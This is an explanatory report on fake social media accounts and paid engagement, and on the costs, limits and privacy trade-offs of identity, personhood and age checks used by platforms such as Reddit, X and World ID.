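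A vendor does not always give its client the answer the client wants. Elon Musk's own experts estimated fewer fake accounts on Twitter than he had claimed. A vendor's interest in the result is a good reason to ask for its error rates and a list of the accounts it flagged, but it does not make the estimate wrong.

### Who loses, and why they rarely organise

The people who gain from inflated counts often earn enough to make the effort worthwhile, while the losses are spread across many people who each lose little. Calas received $2.5 million from Devumi. If 5 million people had each lost 50 cents by trusting his customers' counts, their combined loss would have equaled what he received, but hardly any of them would have taken the time to complain.

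Advertisers may dislike paying for fake followers and still fear a strict law, because they could be accused of breaking it in their own promotions. When the FTC was writing its rule, the Association of National Advertisers was among those who argued that a business should be liable for fake reviews and testimonials only if it actually knew about them. Consumer Reports, which represents consumers, wanted no knowledge test. The FTC kept its standard, under which a business is liable if it "knew or should have known" about them.

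Honest creators may never learn that a rival with fake followers won a contract they could have had. Even if they suspect it, complaining to the sponsor could look like jealousy. Some may decide to buy followers themselves. In an earlier version of their model, Huang and Liu included influencers of low, medium and high quality and found situations in which all three buy fake followers at once. A creator who refuses could then look less popular than she deserves.

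Reddit relies heavily on volunteer moderators and other users to remove posts that break its rules. They know their communities well enough to spot an odd recommendation, but they cannot see which accounts share a phone or an internet address. They can stop working in protest, but the forum they care about would then fill with spam. Readers have the least information, and a person who buys a bad saucepan may not suspect that an advertiser wrote the recommendation.

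| Who | What they gain from fakes | What they lose | What they can see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators who buy followers | Higher fees and status | Little, unless somebody catches them | Their own purchases | Stop buying |
| Honest creators | Nothing | Contracts and visibility | Suspicious growth in rivals' counts | Complain to the platform, sponsor or FTC |
| Owners of accounts built for sponsors | Paid promotion | Accounts that platforms suspend | The whole operation | Stop, or change methods |
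| Brands that plant posts | Sales and mentions by chatbots | Reputation and possible penalties | Their own campaigns, and perhaps rivals' | Disclose that they wrote the posts |
| Reddit | Some extra page views | Trust from readers, advertisers and licence buyers | Logins, votes and devices | Remove fakes and admit outside auditors |
| Agencies and measurement firms | Fees based on larger audiences | Clients who discover the waste | Campaign results and public profiles | Check audiences before reporting them |
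| Politicians | An appearance of support | Credibility, and useful replies from voters | Their own followers and replies | Legislate, or support independent audits |
| Detection companies | Customers | Credibility if their estimates prove wrong | Public data and their own error tests | Publish error rates |
| Advertisers | Nothing, unless they also buy fakes | Money and reliable results | Their own spending and sales | Pay for sales, move budgets or sue |
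| Volunteer moderators | Nothing | Time and the quality of their forums | Posts and odd behaviour in their forums | Remove posts and ban accounts from their forums |
| Readers | Nothing | Time, money and good advice | Public posts and counts | Report accounts or leave |

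## What identity checks would stop and what they would cost

Readers cannot see who runs an account, so some companies and researchers want users to prove something about themselves before they post, vote or follow. "Verification" can mean a texted code, a selfie or a passport scan. Each proves something different, but none shows who wrote a comment or who paid for it.

### Five things a check can establish

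| What the check establishes | Usual method | Fakes it stops | Fakes it misses | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a phone | A code in a text message | Accounts opened without a number | Accounts opened with rented numbers | A number that can link her accounts |
| Presence of a person | Selfie video, face unlock or fingerprint | Software that runs with nobody nearby | Many accounts whose owner passes the check for each | A few seconds, and sometimes a video of her face |
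| One account per person | Iris scan, or a credential based on an official document | One operator posing as many people | Accounts that real people rent out | A scan or document, shown once to the issuer |
| Age | Official document, face scan or digital wallet | Children posing as adults | Any fake that an adult runs | Anything from a bare "over 18" to a passport |
| Legal name | Passport or identity card | Invented and stolen names | Real people who work for a hidden sponsor | Her anonymity towards whoever holds the record |

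Verifying a user's name and limiting each person to one account are separate checks. If a platform looks at a man's passport and keeps no record, it has checked his name, but he can open another account with the same passport. A different system could ensure that no two accounts share an owner without learning any owner's name.

A phone number is weak evidence of identity because sellers rent out verifications for X and Instagram accounts for about ten cents each. It still has some use, and X requires a unique number from contributors to Community Notes, its programme for adding context to misleading posts, to make sock puppets harder to create. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a proposal by researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard and other institutions, gives this example.

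Charging for accounts is another way to deter fakes. Elon Musk gave this as one reason for X's paid subscription, which started at $8 a month and comes with a blue tick. At that price, subscribing 200,000 accounts would cost $1.6 million a month, which few spammers could afford, but a publicity firm could subscribe fifty invented residents for $400 a month. Adler and colleagues add that fees burden poorer users most and do not deter fraud that earns more than the fee. The tick was also weaker evidence of identity than the word "verified" suggested, and the European Commission found that it misled users.

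### Why platforms check only suspects

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the company's system on 25 March 2026 under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Reddit continued to remove about 100,000 accounts a day, and added labels for permitted bots and checks on accounts that behave like software. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the labels moved from posts to account profiles on 31 March. Bots built with Reddit's own tools are labeled "Developer Platform App", and other registered or identified bots are labeled "App". A moderator who runs a script from her personal account may also get a label, so Reddit encourages people to use a separate account for automation.

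If an unlabelled account shows signs of automation, Reddit may ask its owner to confirm that a person is using it, and may restrict the account if nobody does. Huffman said this would happen only in "rare" cases. The first version of the check relied on Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer uses only after someone unlocks it, for example with a face or fingerprint. Reddit receives a digital signature, not the face or fingerprint.

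With passkeys, Reddit could not tell whether the same person had passed the check for several accounts (PPC Land, 2026), so the owner of two hundred bots could pass it for all of them by unlocking his own phone two hundred times. For stronger evidence, Reddit is considering outside biometric services that recognise distinct people. It would use services that inspect government documents only where the law requires them, and Huffman called these the least private and least preferred option.

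X introduced a similar check in October 2026. When its systems flag an account as possibly run by software, the owner must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also planned to test asking users to wave a hand at the camera. A liveness check has to distinguish a living person at the sensor from a substitute such as a photograph (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). Adler and colleagues had warned two years earlier that AI was making the two harder to tell apart. American guidance suggested asking applicants to move their heads during a video call, but AI tools could increasingly imitate such movements. A wave alone would be poor evidence of a living person, though X's software may also check for subtler signs.

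The main reason to check only suspicious accounts is that checks drive away some real users. The imaginary platform described earlier had 100 million accounts, 5 million of them fake, and a detector that flagged 95% of the fakes and 1% of real users. Suppose one in ten real users refuses or fails a check.

| | Check everyone | Check only flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that face the check | 5 million | 4.75 million |
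| Real people who face the check | 95 million | 950,000 |
| Real people lost | 9.5 million | 95,000 |

Checking everyone would reach another 250,000 fake accounts and lose another 9.4 million real users. At the platform's earlier revenue of 15 cents per user per day, that would be $1.4 million a day in lost revenue. Huang and Liu's model also includes the nuisance to real users as a cost of fighting fake accounts.

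The one-in-ten figure is invented, and real rates depend on the document, the site and the alternatives. In an extreme case, Pornhub's traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80% after the state made adult sites check visitors' ages in 2023, according to its owner, Aylo, which opposes such laws. An ordinary social network would presumably lose far fewer users, because few people want to show identification to a pornography site and Pornhub's visitors could easily switch to rivals without checks. But even a 5% loss would matter to a platform that sells advertising.

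DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a security company's survey of account sellers, argues that product teams often weaken identity checks to protect sign-up numbers and usually win against the staff who fight fraud. It presents no internal documents, but the claim fits the incentives, because a product team sees every lost sign-up while the harm from a fake account falls mostly on other people.

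A check can also be less harmful than a ban. X suspended the celebrity news influencer Justin Diego's private second account in April 2026, and asking him to touch his phone's sensor might have saved it. But a person who cannot pass a check is no better off than with a ban. One Reddit user told Huffman's audience that she had lost an Instagram account after a mistaken bot flag and that video recordings of herself had not restored it, according to PPC Land. Reddit planned to use reports from its members, so others feared that opponents would report people with unpopular views to force them through a check.

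Checking only suspicious accounts also misses fakes that don't look suspicious. Even if Reddit had flagged the AI personas that University of Zurich researchers ran in its debate forum, the researchers could have passed a Face ID check themselves.

Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026) describes a free, voluntary badge for adults who record a short video selfie that matches their existing profile photos. This makes it harder to use a stranger's stolen pictures. Someone who posts under an invented name with their own face can still get the badge, because Meta compares the selfie with photos, not official documents. Meta limits the badge to accounts with no evidence of inauthentic behaviour and warns that it doesn't guarantee anyone's trustworthiness. The badge is also no evidence that the person in the photos writes the account's messages.

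### One account per person

To ensure that two accounts have different owners, somebody has to track who has already enrolled. The computer scientist John Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) uses this result to argue for relying on the state, an authority that already exists.

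World ID, which Reddit has considered using, relies instead on a private company, Tools for Humanity, whose co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises. World's system then checks privately whether the same irises have been enrolled before and, if not, gives the person a credential to keep on their phone.

When a site asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that she holds a valid credential. The phone also sends a number that it calculates from a secret and the name of the site:

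number for the site = F(her secret, name of the site)

An identity check can give each user a different number on each site, using a function that always gives the same result for the same input but is impractical to reverse. If a user tries to open a second account on a forum, her number is the same and the forum can refuse. Her number on a dating app is different, so the forum and the app cannot compare numbers to discover that they share a user.

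Adler and colleagues call a general version of this idea "personhood credentials". They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link the holder's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The issuer need not use biometrics. A government could, for example, give a credential to everyone with a tax number without being able to trace its use. The researchers thought AI could not pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography, and their argument depends on both assumptions.

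They also recommend having several issuers, so that people who distrust one can choose another. The maximum number of accounts per person is then:

accounts per person = issuers the site accepts × accounts allowed per credential

A forum that accepted credentials from four issuers and allowed three accounts per credential would let one person open up to twelve accounts. People could still keep an alter ego, but an operator who wanted 10,000 accounts would need at least 834 people. Adler and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance, because a single issuer would stop fake accounts more effectively but hold too much power.

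Porcelli, an independent researcher, applies the idea to the digital identity wallets that every EU member state must by law offer free. A person's wallet shows her official identity data once to an approved issuer, which returns a limited number of signed tokens. The issuer signs them "blind", without seeing them, so it cannot recognise them later. Her browser then uses up one token at each site, and the site learns only that a person vouches for this visitor. Websites don't have to join the wallet system, where each would need to register before asking for anyone's data.

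The limit on tokens is not yet reliable because it needs wallets that restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer. A stricter version without tokens, in which the wallet would prove possession of an identity document without showing it, has been proposed but not built.

Other systems work without governments or scanners. BrightID and Proof of Humanity ask people to vouch for one another, according to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a design study with a similar title to the proposal by Adler and colleagues. Both systems have stayed small; Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

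World is much larger. It reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and now says it has verified about 18 million people. Even if all of them used Meta's apps every day, they would be one in two hundred of Meta's daily users, so a large platform could not yet require World ID without excluding nearly everyone. In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its own cryptocurrency, to expand the system on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). Adler and colleagues warn that such tokens can complicate the relationship between issuers and the people they certify.

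The proposal by Adler and colleagues has a possible conflict of interest too. Two of its three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, and the paper thanks one of that company's employees for detailed explanations. But the paper states that it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system, and its co-authors disagreed about whether to build on biometrics, government documents or personal contacts.

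### When the verified person is for hire

A student could prove that she is a unique person, open her one permitted account and rent it to a publicity firm for $5 a month. She would pass every check because her phone, face, age and name are all real. People already solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each, and Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services set no limit on accounts, with people passing the checks and then handing the accounts to software. They propose limiting accounts and adding expiry dates or regular re-authentication, so that a credential stops working once its original holder drops out.

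World already has a face check that runs on the user's phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design for re-authentication that would instead compare faces inside a protected cloud computer, where the software has access to the raw biometric data. A face check can stop a thief, but it does much less to stop a student who will look into the camera once a month for $5.

Idena, a cryptocurrency network, had this problem with real people. Its members had to take periodic tests, all at the same time so that nobody could sit two at once. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, followed the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. They found that hidden pools of accounts soon appeared. Some were cooperative, but "puppeteers" controlled most of them and at best paid the members for repeatedly proving their uniqueness.

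According to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, a summary of the same research, three entities controlled about 19% of Idena's accounts and 24% of its rewards. Idena had kept out software but let in people who acted on someone else's instructions. It paid its verified members, which gave puppeteers a direct reason to recruit them. It also had only several thousand members, so a few puppeteers could dominate it more easily than they could a large platform. A social network would not pay people for being verified, but publicity firms and scammers might.

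A limit on accounts still raises the price of a campaign:

monthly cost = (accounts needed ÷ accounts allowed per person) × rent per person

If each person could have only one account and renting someone's verified identity cost $5 a month, fifty invented residents would cost $250 a month and a network of 200,000 accounts would cost $1 million. With ten accounts per person, as X allows, those costs would fall to $25 and $100,000. Proof of personhood could therefore make a huge spam network too expensive to run but hardly deter a property developer who needs only fifty fake residents in one town.

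A monthly account fee would also raise costs for sellers of fake engagement if platforms limited what each account could do. An account that cost $5 a month and could follow only 200 people a month would add 2.5 cents to the cost of each fake follower. In 2020, fake Instagram followers sold for about half a cent each.

A person with a hundred AI agents would face the same limit. If a forum allowed her one account, the agents could not pose as a hundred strangers, though one of them could still run that account all day. Adler and colleagues accept this because one fake profile does less harm than many, and the forum can ban her permanently if it catches her. In their scheme, people could also use credentials openly to show that a real person stands behind an AI assistant. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World added verification of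 AI agents to its tools for banks in October 2026.

Proving that a person owns an account therefore does not prove that a person writes its posts. Porcelli says this about his own design, which lets a person vouch for a page that a machine wrote. Reddit has made the same choice. Huffman called writing with AI "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said that Reddit aimed to have a live human behind each account. A forum that wanted people to write their own comments would still have to look for signs of automation, such as an account that posts around the clock, and so would still face the detection problem.

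Paid human commenters pass every identity check without lying about who they are. Fifty students who secretly take money to praise a shampoo each have their own phone, face and name. The only things that help against them are evidence of payment and rules that require them to disclose it.

### Real names in South Korea and China

South Korea tried the strictest of these checks on a national scale. From 2007 its largest websites had to confirm users' identities before letting them comment, usually with their resident registration numbers. The rule first covered sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, and from 2009 those with more than 100,000. Users could still post under nicknames, which hid their names from other readers but not from the site.

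The law targeted abuse more than astroturfing, and its measured effect on abuse was small. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total to 13.0% in the year after the law took effect, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the law caused the drop. Daegon Cho and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that swearing and similar behaviour fell overall, but mainly among people who commented only once or twice, while the heaviest commenters hardly changed. Committed campaigners comment a lot, so this finding suggests that identity checks may do little to restrain them.

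The drawbacks were easier to see. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than collect names. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two Korean services under one owner. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name law in August 2012. It found no clear reduction in illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites and that foreigners without a registration number could not take part.

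Neither the regulator nor Cho and colleagues measured fake accounts, so South Korea's experience does not show that name checks fail to stop them. The intelligence service's campaign before the 2012 election doesn't show this either, because it used Twitter, which never asked Korean users for a registration number. But the agency would have had little trouble supplying real people's details if Twitter had asked.

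China still requires platforms to verify their users' identities, and sellers have responded by offering accounts that are already verified. DomainTools found a Chinese-language wholesaler advertising TikTok accounts as "already real-name verified" for 23.30 yuan (about $3.20) each. That is roughly 29 times the average price of a phone verification for TikTok, so the stricter check appears to make accounts more expensive but not unavailable.

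DomainTools inferred that these accounts had cleared China's national identity check. But it relied on the sellers' own listings, which may exaggerate, and TikTok does not operate in mainland China, so the label could refer to some other check. The survey also covered shops that claimed to sell verified accounts at Stripe, a payment company with strong legal reasons to verify its customers' identities. Such shops can sell hijacked accounts as well as new ones, and a hijacked account stays verified until somebody notices the theft.

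Identity checks work well against one kind of fakery, impersonation. Requiring an identity document would have stopped most of the net neutrality comments that contractors filed under other people's names in 2017, but it would also have required every genuine commenter to show one before giving the government an opinion.

Name checks don't protect against an organiser who controls them, though. The Chinese government, for example, already knew who its covert commenters in Zhanggong were.

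### The dispute over anonymity

Supporters of personhood checks argue that the alternatives are getting worse. Detectors struggle with text from language models, and AI can solve the puzzles that used to keep out bots. Adler and colleagues fear that platforms with no private way to recognise people will eventually demand passports, which would link each person's legal name to a record of their online activity. On this view, an anonymous credential protects privacy because it replaces a more intrusive check. Huffman made a similar case, saying the internet needed systems in which account information, usage data and identity "never mix". He summarised Reddit's promise as "we don't know your name but we do want to know you're a person" in an interview reported by Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026).

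Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian agreed that something had to change but wrote that he did not know how to sell face-scanning to Reddit's users. Several of those users said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks mandatory, however carefully it designed them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has long opposed mandatory checks because they expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous and create stores of sensitive data. For example, the chat platform Discord said in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' official documents, which a contractor had collected to settle disputes over age.

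Dissidents have the most to lose from identity checks. Suppose a woman writes anonymously about corruption in her government. If her country registers SIM cards, the police could use her phone number to find her. A selfie video would give the platform a picture of her face, whereas Face ID would keep her face data on her phone. A record of her legal name would be the most dangerous, because a court, a thief or a bribed employee could obtain it years later.

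A personhood credential from an issuer outside her country would protect her much better in principle, but Adler and colleagues acknowledge several ways it could fail in practice. Her government could block the scanners or refuse credentials to its critics. Websites could still recognise her by her browser, which the credential doesn't disguise. She might also stay silent because she doesn't trust the cryptography, which few people can check. And if a platform allows one account per person, a mistaken suspension would shut her out for good. X already bans suspended users from opening replacement accounts, and a credential would make that ban much harder to evade.

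Identity checks would be a barrier for people without official identification. Adler and colleagues cite figures that put their number at about 850 million worldwide, and recommend that credentials unlock extra features but remain optional for basic use.

Critics doubt that a voluntary credential would stay voluntary. If most honest users verify themselves, readers may dismiss everyone else as bots, which would put people who refuse at a disadvantage even if no rule required a check. Adler and colleagues expect much the same effect on unverified AI agents and welcome it there, but they list it as a risk for human speech. The US Supreme Court once called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent", in a case about unsigned leaflets, which nobody assumed came from a machine.

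The two sides therefore disagree partly about the future of detection. If platforms can keep finding fakes from logins, devices and behaviour, a universal check would bring a modest gain along with its drawbacks. If AI agents become impossible to tell from people on that evidence too, an open forum will have to accept them, check everyone or close, and Digg closed partly because of bots. The critics' concern about abuse by governments would be just as serious in either case, so the choice of issuer matters as much as the quality of the cryptography.

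### Whether age-check laws change the calculation

Checks are no longer entirely optional for platforms. Britain has required strong age checks for pornography and some other harmful material since July 2025. Since December 2025, Australia has required the largest social platforms, including Reddit and X, to keep out children under 16. In the United States, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on adult sites in June 2025, and other states have similar laws.

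These laws weaken the main commercial reason for checking only suspects. When every large competitor must check ages, a platform that does so loses fewer users to rivals, although some people will still find sites that ignore the law or disguise their location with a VPN. The platform also has to build or buy a checking system to comply. Huffman linked the two kinds of check in an earlier update quoted by Social Media Today, writing that Reddit would have to find out whether its users were human and, in some places, whether they were adults.

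An age check alone does not stop fake accounts, because an adult can pass it and then let software run the account. It also may not show whether several accounts belong to the same person. The EU's age-verification system issues an adult's phone with batches of single-use proofs that she is old enough, so that sites cannot recognise her from one visit to the next. That protects her privacy but could also let her confirm many accounts on the same site. In April 2026, the European Commission urged member states to make the system available by the end of the year.

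Some age checks don't require an identity document. X has been developing one that uses its chatbot, Grok, to estimate age from a selfie, and platforms can also infer that a user is an adult if the account is twenty years old. A bot using an account that old would pass the same check.

Platforms could combine age checks with checks that users are human, and the law might make that cheap, but doing so would increase the privacy risk. According to Porcelli, one provider serves more than 60% of the websites that verify ages in the American states that require it. It often collects face photographs, government documents and the name of the site the person is visiting. If social networks used the same provider to confirm that users were human, it could also learn who uses which network. European data protection law limits the reuse of data collected for another purpose, so a platform there could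 not simply turn its age records into a register of unique people.

A design like Porcelli's would avoid much of this by having the wallet confirm that a user is a real person without passing on a name or an age. It is less certain that platforms would adopt it without legal pressure. They would learn how many distinct people use them, and a company whose reported audience included many undetected fakes might not want to know.
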